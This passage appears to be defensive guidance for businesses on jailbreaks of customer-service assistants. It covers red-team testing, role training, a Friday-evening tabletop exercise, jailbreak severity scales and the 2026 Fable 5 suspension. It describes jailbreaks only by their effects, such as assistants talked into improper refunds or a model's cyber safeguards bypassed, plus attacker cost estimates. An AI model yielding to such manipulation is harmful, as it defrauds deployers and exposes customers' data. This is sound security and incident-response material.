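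A fixed benchmark is more useful for finding weak systems than for certifying strong ones, because a model that passes may still fail against new attacks. Timm and colleagues designed theirs as a minimum standard, built from attacks that other developers already defend against, so the provider of a model that fails could have fixed the problem.

The retailer's private test set has one advantage over all of these because no provider has trained on it. The retailer can still make it less reliable by tailoring the assistant's instructions to those 300 attempts. It should therefore hold half of them back, as it does with its filter policy, and replace some every few months with new ones from its logs.

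### Automated suites, hired testers and bug bounties

| | Cost | Coverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suite | Low per attempt, plus staff time to check verdicts | Thousands of known attacks, repeatable after every change | The deployer's own rules, unless someone adds them |
| Hired testers | Fees for days of skilled work | Fewer goals, but testers adapt and can learn the refund rules | Later versions of the system |
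| Bug bounty | A reward for each valid finding, plus staff time to read every report | Unpredictable, from many people with different ideas | Anything that nobody chooses to look at |

Automated suites can be very large. S-Eval, for example, generates more than 220,000 test prompts in English and Chinese, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). Smaller tools are easier to start with. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how to connect a company's own application and run the Singapore tests on it. None of these suites will include attempts to get around the kitchen shop's refund rules, so the retailer has to write those itself.

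Hired testers can work on such rules. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a Singapore pilot in which the testing company PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot that answers passengers' questions at Changi Airport, refining its prompts as it went. Fixed test suites lack this refinement, which is the costly part of the work.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws. It suits a company with a well-known product and a team that can sort real findings from worthless ones. If few people take part, a month without reports is little evidence of safety, because the company doesn't know how often anyone tried to break the system. Participants also need a separate copy of the system to attack, because the company couldn't tell them from real attackers on the live one.

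The retailer could reasonably run its own automated tests after each change and hire testers before the assistant first handles money, but it doesn't need a bounty programme.

### What a small firm should ask its supplier

A small firm that buys a finished chatbot usually can't pay for any of this, but the seller can spread the cost over all its customers. The firm should ask for the evidence:

- Which version did you test, and were the instructions, filters and tools the same as ours will be?
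- How many different attempts did you make at each outcome, and how many succeeded?
- Could the attackers adapt after a refusal?
- Who or what judged the answers, and how many did a person check?
- How many honest requests did the system refuse?
- What have you changed since, and did you test again?
- Does the contract allow us to run our own tests?

Readers can't answer any of these questions from the claim "We block over 99% of attacks", which could be based on thousands of copies of one old attack. "We made 300 different attempts on the current version with the refund tool connected, two succeeded, and a person read every answer" is much better evidence, despite the two failures.

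If the seller names the underlying model, the firm can also look for public comparisons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. These estimates concern weapons and cyberattacks, so they indicate how much effort a provider puts into safeguards, but not whether a shop's chatbot will give away a discount.

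A firm that gets no useful answers can still make 30 varied jailbreak attempts of its own in an afternoon. Even if all of them fail, the true success rate could be 10%, so the firm shouldn't connect the chatbot to any payment or record whose misuse it couldn't accept.

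## Training for each role

The retailer's controls depend on a developer to set the assistant's permissions, an analyst to read its alerts, and the owner to decide when to switch off a tool. Each needs to know something different about jailbreaks, and most other employees need to know very little. The UK government's Code requires organisations to tailor AI security training to people's roles, but it sets out the content only for developers, who must learn secure coding and system design for AI.

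Sotiropoulos goes further for chatbots, setting out training by role. Engineers learn secure coding, including how to check inputs, and heads of security learn governance and incident response. Risk officers learn threat modelling, and IT operations staff learn to maintain controls on live systems. The list leaves out customer service staff, who are often the first to hear about a jailbreak, and the people who negotiate with suppliers.

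### What each role needs to learn

| Role | Decisions it makes | What it must know about jailbreaks | Exercise | Check on competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | How much risk to accept; who may take the assistant offline | Some attacks will always work, and limits on tools reduce the damage | Choose between two launch plans with different worst losses | Can state the largest plausible loss and name the owner |
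| System's owner | Launch, change or stop | Which harm scenarios remain, and what reopens the risk assessment | Lead the Friday evening exercise below | Switches off the refund tool on a test copy within ten minutes |
| Developers and integrators | Permissions, limits and logging | The model may ignore its instructions, and text it reads may be hostile | Find the excessive permissions in a mock set-up | A colleague reviews their next real change |
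| Security analysts | Which alerts to read; what caused an incident | How a jailbreak, an injection and a plain error differ in the log | Sort 40 old conversations, four of them attacks | Count of missed attacks and of honest customers wrongly accused |
| Procurement and legal staff | Which supplier to use, and on what terms | Test results apply to one version and set-up; providers exclude some harms | Compare a vague supplier's answers with a precise one's | Their next contract covers model changes, records and an incident contact |
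| Customer-facing staff | Whether to approve an exception; when to report | The assistant's promise doesn't prove that a refund is due | Answer a customer who quotes such a promise | Share of planted improper requests they catch |
| Ordinary users | What to paste into an AI tool; when to report an answer | Pasted text can contain instructions | Report a strange answer from the tool that drafts product descriptions | The report reaches the right person with the conversation attached |

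In a shop with five employees, one person may have to train for three of the roles in this table. The shop can cut the reading but should keep the exercises, since they take little time and reveal practical problems, such as a password that only one person knows. Sotiropoulos suggests that smaller organisations train developers through code reviews and mentoring, with written coding standards that refer to published guidelines. This costs less than a course, and developers learn on the system the shop uses.

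Most of the checks examine work instead of asking questions about it, because a developer can pass a quiz on least privilege and still connect the assistant through the customer service team's account to save time. *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), NIST's guide to security training, recommends stating each outcome as something the learner will be able to do, using a measurable verb. Following that advice, an outcome would be "switches off the refund tool within ten minutes" rather than "understands jailbreaks".

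### A working jailbreak on a Friday evening

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and say what they would do. The retailer's could take two hours, with one employee as facilitator. (All the figures are illustrative.)

At 20:00 on a Friday, a customer posts wording online that gets the assistant to refund pans the courier has delivered. The refunds average €90, and each is below the €100 limit. The assistant has already paid out €6,400 that day, and the payment system will stop it at €8,000. The only information about the wording on the facilitator's card is that it works, so nobody needs to see or invent it.

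| Role | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | No decision, if the owner already has authority to act | Whether to make a public statement | Whether to accept the risk that remains when refunds resume |
| System's owner | Whether to switch off refunds or the whole assistant | Whether staff can handle refunds by hand over the weekend | When to switch refunds back on |
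| Developers and integrators | How to disable refunds without breaking order look-ups | Whether the trick reaches anything besides refunds | Which fix to make, and whether it passes a new test |
| Security analysts | Whether the post is genuine | Which accounts used the trick, and since when | Whether monitoring should have caught it sooner |
| Procurement and legal staff | No decision | What to ask of the provider; whether anyone's data leaked | Whether to reclaim the refunds |
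| Customer-facing staff | Whom to call | What to tell honest customers whose refunds are late | Which disputed refunds need legal advice |
| Ordinary users | Whether to report the post (yes) or try the trick (no) | No decision | Whether they have seen anything similar |

The owner's first decision, whether to switch off refunds, should be easy. If nobody acts, attackers could take the remaining €1,600 that evening and up to €8,000 on each of the next two days, or €17,600 by midnight on Sunday. Switching off refunds would send about 133 requests a day to staff, which would cost about €200 a day at three minutes each and €30 an hour. Because a false alarm costs so little, the owner doesn't have to wait for the analyst to confirm the post.

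The exercise mainly tests whether anyone can carry out this decision at 20:00 on a Friday, so the facilitator can say that the owner isn't answering the phone. If nobody else has both the authority and the password, the retailer has found a serious problem without losing any money.

Further complications can make the later decisions harder. At 21:00, refunds reach the daily ceiling and honest customers start to complain. The duty manager may raise the ceiling, which would be right on an ordinary busy day in January but here would pay the attackers. The manager can tell the two situations apart only by looking at what the refunds are for, so needs access to that list as well as the control that raises the ceiling.

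On Saturday at noon, someone claims online that the same wording reveals other customers' addresses. Nobody has confirmed this, and it is probably false. The owner could still reasonably switch off order look-ups until a developer has checked, because the retailer has already decided that it won't accept the exposure of addresses and the check should take about an hour.

On Monday, the provider replies that refund tricks fall outside its reporting scheme, so the developers have to fix the problem themselves. They could make the payment system send refund requests to staff whenever the courier has recorded a delivery. This would work whatever the customer writes.

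The facilitator should write down how long each decision took and who was missing, then run the exercise again after the retailer has fixed the problems. A second run with the same story will go faster partly because everyone remembers it, so the facilitator should change the details. The notes also help show that the retailer has tested its incident plan, as the UK Code requires.

### What the law and the frameworks ask for

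The EU AI Act's literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new text, organisations explicitly do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

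The duty still requires an organisation to consider what its staff already know, where they use the system, and the people they use it on. It also covers others who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf. If the retailer hires an outside call centre to handle conversations that the assistant passes on, the duty covers the call centre's workers too.

The amendment makes it harder to say what would break the rule. Before the change, European Commission guidance warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be insufficient. That is still sensible advice, but a company that did only this could now argue that it had taken a measure. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Commission had said that enforcement would begin on 3 August 2026, a week after the weaker wording took effect.

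The AI literacy duty does not mention jailbreaks. The Act's definition of AI literacy, in the European Union's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers awareness of AI's opportunities and risks and of the harm it can cause. A general course on invented facts and biased answers could satisfy much of that without teaching staff what to do when a customer talks the assistant into a refund. A deployer can pay for both kinds of training from the same course budget, but it has to add the part on jailbreaks itself.

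A think tank has proposed a way to match literacy training to people's work. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes three cumulative tiers, which depend on how someone uses AI and not on seniority or job title:

| Tier | Who is in it | What they learn | What the organisation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All relevant staff and contractors | What AI is, its common risks, and where to report problems | That the training or a similar measure took place |
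| L1 | People who must use an AI system in their job | How that system fails, how to check its answers, and when to escalate | Training on that system, with written reasons for choosing it |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise malfunctions, and when to intervene | A competence assessment, reviewed yearly or when the system changes |

The tiers fit the retailer's ordinary users well but the owner badly. Because the kitchen assistant isn't a high-risk system under the Act, the owner would fall into L1, alongside an employee who uses a chatbot to draft emails, despite being responsible for a system that pays out €5,000 a day and has access to home addresses. The retailer should apply L2's competence assessment to the owner and to anyone who can change the assistant's permissions.

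NIST's guide divides staff in a similar way, from a security perspective. Merritt and colleagues wrote it for US federal agencies, but other organisations may use it freely. They place everyone in an "all users" group, then add training for people whose accounts have special access and for people with significant security or privacy responsibilities. At the retailer, a developer who can change the assistant's permissions belongs to both of these additional groups. The head of customer service may have no special access but still has significant responsibilities as the owner, so a list based on account permissions would miss the most important person.

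The guide treats AI mainly as something employees need to learn to use. One of its worked examples teaches them to find approved generative AI tools, choose one that suits their job and complete a task with it. The retailer can keep that structure and change the outcome, for example to "report a suspicious answer with the conversation attached".

For specialists, Merritt and colleagues refer readers to the NICE Framework, a US catalogue that breaks cybersecurity jobs into tasks and the knowledge and skills each task needs. The retailer could describe its analyst's work in the same way. The task is to decide whether an improper refund came from a jailbreak, which requires knowing what each field in the log means and being able to read a conversation alongside the delivery record. The retailer would find it easier to recruit and test candidates against this description than against "experience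 of AI security". It will have to write its own versions for the owner and for customer service, since those aren't cybersecurity jobs.

### Whether security training works

The best evidence comes from phishing, where attackers send emails that trick employees into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many organisations send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this method at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

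The study covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of fake emails in 2023. The medical centre randomly assigned each person to one of five groups of roughly 3,950. Four groups each saw a different training page after a click, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about the particular email. The control group saw an ordinary error message, so they never learned that the email was a test.

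Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant but very small compared with the differences between emails. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

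More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one and left. This may mean that interactive training works, or that the people who finish it are more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a static page showed no such benefit. People who completed several static pages even had worse results.

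The medical centre also requires a security course every year. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This part of the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it couldn't compare people who took the course with people who never had. But if the course taught something useful that people gradually forgot, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often.

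Two other studies had similar results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training didn't make them more resistant and may have made some more likely to click. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that the training helped by periodically reminding employees of the threat, but its content made little difference because they rarely read it.

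Some evidence is more favourable, but much of it comes from laboratory volunteers, who may spend 15 minutes on material that an employee closes at once. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. These organisations may also have had larger security budgets, so the training may not have caused the difference.

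There is even less evidence for AI training. Interface reports that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 requires. It also cites a 2024 review which found that validated AI literacy tests were designed for students and the general public, not for workplaces. Interface therefore advises against introducing a certificate yet. It would mostly prove attendance, and companies might buy untested courses to get it.

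### How far the phishing results apply

Awareness training can help prevent phishing because the attacker relies on an employee to click a link. When a customer jailbreaks a retailer's assistant, no employee takes part in the conversation, so staff training can't prevent it. Training can help only with noticing the jailbreak afterwards and with internal tools that employees paste text into.

The phishing results probably do apply to people who make the same quick judgement many times a day. An employee approving refunds is in much the same position as one working through a full inbox. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* concludes that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the employees most likely to click. If the same is true of refund approvals, another course on jailbreaks won't help much. Lain and colleagues found that warnings on suspicious emails worked well,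 which supports showing the courier's delivery record on the approval screen.

The most encouraging result from the same study was that employees who reported suspicious emails allowed the company to detect new campaigns quickly. They kept reporting over long periods, and handling the reports took an acceptable amount of work. A customer service team could detect jailbreaks in the same way, because one employee who notices a strange refund can alert the owner to a trick before hundreds of customers try it. The UK Code also recommends encouraging employees to report AI security risks. Employees will probably stop reporting if they don't have one obvious place to send reports or don't get an answer.

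Training for people who configure systems may work better than these studies suggest. A developer decides the assistant's permissions once, with time to think, and the decision applies to all 200,000 conversations a month. Someone can also test whether the assistant can open another customer's order. In the retailer's risk assessment, giving the assistant its own limited account cut the expected loss by €10,000 a month. Suppose a day's training for two developers costs €1,000. It would pay for itself within a month if it had a one in ten chance of preventing the mistake that the limited account corrected.

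By comparison, an hour of awareness training for 100 employees would cost €3,000 in wages. Once the assistant has its own account, the expected loss from improper refunds is only €200 a month, so even if the training prevented all of them, it would take 15 months to recover the cost. Ten minutes on what to paste and where to report would cost €500 and cover most of what an ordinary user can act on.

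The case for training developers rests on this reasoning, not on a trial. The reasoning could also be wrong about the cause, because a developer may know about least privilege and ignore it to meet a deadline. Requiring a second person to approve every new permission would catch the mistake in either case. The retailer should have this rule regardless, and use training to make the second person's review effective.

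### Measuring the retailer's own training

Merritt and colleagues recommend evaluating training at four levels: whether people found it useful, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and what changed for the organisation. They suggest asking about behaviour three to six months after the training, when people have had time to apply it. For the retailer's developers, that means looking at the permissions of the tool they connected most recently.

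The last level is the hardest to measure. Merritt and colleagues give the example of an organisation that trains its staff to use AI and also requires a supervisor's approval. If things go well, it still has to work out which of the two was responsible. The retailer will face the same difficulty if improper refunds fall after a course, because it may have changed a filter in the same month.

A before-and-after score can also mislead, as the phishing emails show. If staff missed 30% of planted refund requests in March and 5% in June, they may have improved, or June's requests may have been more obvious. The usual remedy is to train half the staff first and give both halves the same test. But Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,095 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. A shop with 30 customer service employees can't measure an effect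 that small, but it can measure how many minutes a report takes to reach the owner and whether the person on duty can switch off refunds.

### Teaching recognition without teaching attacks

Training material spreads when employees forward slides or contractors keep copies, so a working jailbreak from a course can end up online. Under the Code, organisations should still keep all staff aware of the latest AI threats and any available ways to reduce them.

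Most employees can learn to recognise a jailbreak by its effects. For example, a shop's assistant might refuse a request three times and then agree, refund a pan as undelivered when the courier had delivered it, or write in a tone the shop would never use. Several customers might also ask for the same unusual thing within an hour. Employees can learn these signs without learning how to carry out a jailbreak, and the signs remain useful when the wording of attacks changes.

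For customer service staff, the trainer can use real conversations in which a jailbreak worked, replacing the successful message with a short description, such as "the customer rewords the request". Staff still see the AI's refusals, its eventual reply and any refund, which is all they would need to report a jailbreak. The trainer should also remove customers' names and addresses.

The practice conversations should include plenty of honest customers. If half of them are attacks, staff will learn to suspect anyone who complains twice. Only about one real conversation in 2,000 is hostile, but using that proportion would leave staff almost no attacks to practise on. As a compromise, the analysts' exercise in the table has four attacks in 40 conversations. Wrongly accusing a customer counts as an error, to discourage excessive suspicion.

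Analysts and testers need to read complete attacks to judge why one worked and whether a fix stops it. Sotiropoulos also recommends training developers and other technical staff in red teaming, or attacking their own system to find its weaknesses. They can practise on the retailer's test copy, under the same access rules as its other tests. Many developers don't need this practice, because they can run an automated test suite and read only which outcomes occurred.

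Other staff who are never shown the wording of a jailbreak may expect it to look like computer code and overlook a polite, slightly odd complaint. A trainer can correct this by describing the general approach in a sentence, for example that attackers often invent a sympathetic story. That gives little help to an attacker, who could find far more detailed advice online.

Sotiropoulos says large organisations should review their training material at least once a year. The retailer should also update it after each incident, while people still remember what happened. A two-line message about last month's improper refund, with the address for reports, may do more good than a new set of slides, given the evidence that reminders matter more than content.

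## Rating and responding to a reported jailbreak

When someone reports a working jailbreak, a deployer has to decide how serious it is and what to switch off, usually before knowing all the facts. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to make that decision about Fable 5. They disagreed, and every organisation that used the model lost access to it the same night.

### The suspension of Fable 5

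The dates and times below come from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), whose source for the 90-minute demand was close to the company.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
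| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

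Officials described a serious breach. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though nobody has explained the evidence.

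Anthropic disputed nearly all of it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which had been used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. After two weeks of further work, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

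Anthropic's account of the severity has better support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had used the model as defenders are supposed to use it. She got the report from Anthropic, but she was judging the document itself, while the officials quoted in the press gave no test results. Who said what by phone on 12 June is still disputed. The officials faced a difficult decision because the warning came from a major investor in Anthropic and they had only hours to assess it.

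### How the CJS scale works

Both sides lacked an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

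- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
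- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores 0.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or public it is. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another known one.

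*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples at the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack that common tutorials already teach is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many programs, which became public in December 2021. Suppose that a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it in December 2021, so capability gain is high and the reviewer goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this flaw, breadth is 0, which keeps the sum down. The reviewer could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason for doing so. Today every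 scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0 and the same behaviour by the model is rated CJS-0.

Amazon's finding shows how much a rating can depend on that first axis. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, capability gain was at or near 0. If the officials were right that the workaround opened all of the stronger model's abilities, both gain and breadth were close to the maximum. The way to settle this was to give other public models the same tasks. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known to make that comparison first, though 90 minutes was probably too short for it.

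A jailbreak's rating is measured against existing tools, so it falls when competitors release equally capable models, even though the victims of an attack are no better off. Any CJS rating therefore needs a date beside it. Anthropic's approach still makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, since a fix achieves little when attackers can use another model. It makes less sense as a measure of how dangerous AI has become.

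### CNAS's axes and two other proposals

The think tank CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. They overlap with Anthropic's, but CNAS wrote them for government officials and didn't limit them to cybersecurity.

| What the reviewer asks | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the results? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
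| Does it last through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or long work by an agent |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Diffusion, in part |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How do the answers combine? | A sum, with a floor | No formula |

Depth is a useful addition for anyone who deploys an agent, because a technique that produces one bad sentence may fail before the agent finishes a task with several steps. The kitchen retailer's assistant, for example, has to look up an order, request a refund and answer the customer. CNAS also wants US agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before rating it. These tests would have produced the comparison that was missing on 12 June.

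0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using a formula described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of providers affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, the range of subjects for 30%, and the danger of the output for 30%. A technique that works on one provider out of five and one model out of 31 gets only about half a point from the first two parts. The formula is easy to check, but it gives a higher score to a technique that affects many companies, even if each of them loses little.

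In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed another rating, which grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, so it overlaps with much of CJS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the new rating to CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities.

### When providers grade their own jailbreaks

A provider that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to rate them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say providers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They also found that providers' criteria vary so much that a flaw one company puts in its top category might matter little to another. Gleave, who runs a testing organisation with good contacts at these companies, reports that the companies listen but contest its severity ratings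 and set their own timetables for fixes.

Some rubrics are also secret. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, according to its "sole criteria and discretion" and an internal grading rubric. CJS is an improvement because anyone can read its criteria and dispute a score.

The floor rule makes CJS look harder to manipulate than it is. It stops a provider from lowering a total, but a provider that sets capability gain to 0 never calculates a total. That score depends on which other models the provider chooses for comparison and how hard it tries to get the same result from them. Publishing a comparison that outsiders can repeat would solve most of this problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose appeals to an independent expert, with published figures on how often the provider overrules that expert.

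Moving the scale to a neutral body might also help. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, suggests several industry bodies and favours OWASP, a non-profit security group that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of the scoring project, but the concern about software companies assessing their own work is still reasonable.

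The newsletter's more important lesson is that a jailbreak score, like a CVSS score, leaves out facts needed to decide how urgently to respond. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score, even though the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision process that takes such facts into account. Similarly, the same jailbreak technique may be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers.

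### A rating for the retailer

Suppose that a customer finds wording that gets the retailer's assistant to refund pans the courier has delivered. On the CJS scale, this is a 0. The customer has gained no ability to attack computers, and Anthropic lists fraud as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. Yet if the wording spreads online, the retailer could lose €8,000 a day, the most its payment system will pay out. (All the retailer's figures are illustrative.)

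A deployer therefore needs its own rating, based on what the jailbreak reached in its own system. Four levels are enough:

| Level | What the jailbreak reached | Example | Deadline for containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Words that hurt nobody | An obscene limerick | Next working day |
| 2 | The retailer's money, through one or two accounts | An €85 refund for a delivered pan | Four hours |
| 3 | The retailer's money, through a public technique; or text that helps someone harm others | A post with wording that works; a message written to defraud a victim | Ten minutes |
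| 4 | Another person's data or safety | A stranger learns where a customer lives | Ten minutes |

The person on duty picks the highest level that fits, without adding anything up. The levels have no equivalent of capability gain, because it makes no difference to the retailer whether a thief could have got the same refund from a rival shop's assistant. Discoverability matters more than it does on CJS. The same technique costs €85 if only one customer knows it but thousands if it spreads on a forum, so it moves from level 2 to level 3 as soon as someone posts it there.

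The retailer can use the same floor rule, under which anyone on duty may raise the level but only the owner may lower it, with a written reason. Otherwise a tired employee has an incentive to rate a leak of addresses as level 1.

The retailer should still treat a high CJS rating as a warning that the model may change. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Measures made in a hurry may well block harmless requests too. When Fable 5 became unavailable because of a dispute about cyberattacks, a shop that used it would have lost its assistant even though the dispute had nothing to do with the shop's business.

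### Eight steps, with owners and deadlines

The deadlines below are suggestions for a report at level 3 or 4. A small firm can give all eight steps to one person if a deputy has the same passwords.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | The system's owner, or whoever is on duty | 10 minutes |
| Confirm | Security analyst | 1 hour |
| Preserve the logs | Security analyst | 1 hour, and before anyone changes the instructions |
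| Tell the provider | Owner, with the analyst's notes | Same day |
| Notify authorities and those affected | Legal staff | People in danger at once; authorities within the legal limit |
| Fix | Developers | 3 working days, or the tool stays off |
| Retest | Someone who didn't write the fix | Before the tool goes back on |
| Review | Owner | 2 weeks |

At levels 1 and 2, the analyst should confirm the report before anyone switches anything off. At levels 3 and 4, containment should come before confirmation, because waiting an hour can do more harm than acting on a false alarm.

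To **contain** the jailbreak, the owner can disable a tool, tighten a filter, switch to another model or shut the assistant down. Disabling the refund tool costs about €200 a day in staff time and works however the jailbreak is worded. Tightening a filter is quick, but an attacker can reword the message, and the filter will wrongly flag more harmless conversations. If it flagged 3% of them instead of 1%, about 200 customers a day would be affected instead of 67. Switching models may defeat a technique that works only on the current one, but the new model may have weaknesses that nobody at the retailer has looked for.

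A full shutdown is the most expensive choice. The assistant handles about 6,700 conversations a day, and at three minutes each, the retailer would need more than 40 full-time employees to replace it. It should shut the assistant down only if addresses are leaking and nobody knows through which tool.

To confirm a report, the analyst tries the reported wording on the test copy, never on the live system. Several failures in a row don't prove the report false. If a technique works one time in five, three attempts will all fail about 51% of the time, and it takes 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Checking the payment records may be faster, since a batch of refunds for delivered pans is good evidence even if the analyst can't reproduce the jailbreak.

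**The analyst preserves the logs.** The retailer deletes conversation text after 90 days, so the analyst has to exempt the relevant conversations. The analyst also records which versions of the model, filters and instructions were running, because a well-meaning developer may change the instructions within minutes. The provider may delete its copy sooner than the retailer does, so the analyst should ask the provider the same day to preserve it.

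The organisation should report the jailbreak to the provider. A useful report gives the model version, the times, the request identifiers, what the assistant did and how often the technique works. The organisation should share the jailbreak's wording only through a private channel. It should leave customers' names out of the report, especially because Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

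If a stranger uses a jailbreak to obtain a customer's address, the organisation should notify her immediately, even if the investigation has hardly begun. The message should tell her what the stranger learned, when, and who she can call. It doesn't need to explain how the jailbreak worked.

**Fix.** The payment system rule from the Friday evening exercise, which refers refunds for delivered pans to staff, is a better fix than adding a sentence to the instructions that forbids the reported trick. The added sentence will probably stop that wording and little else.

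**Retest.** The tester tries the original wording, variations on it, and honest requests that resemble it. If sixty varied attempts all fail, the success rate is probably no higher than about 5%. The retailer's risk assessment put the rate at 5% before the trick appeared, so this result would show only that the fix had probably brought the rate back to that level or lower. The owner can then switch refunds back on with a lower cap and raise the cap after a week without incidents.

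The most useful numbers in the review are the time from the first misuse to the first report and the time from that report to containment. If customers had been using the trick for nine days before an employee noticed, the retailer needs better monitoring, and faster containment would have made little difference. The retailer also uses the review to update its risk assessment and add a new example to its training.

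### When the model disappears or changes

On 12 June, users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the directive reached Anthropic. In Paris and Berlin, it was about 4 a.m. on Saturday. Access returned more than 18 days later, but only on Anthropic's own services. The company said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", so deployers who bought it there may have waited longer.

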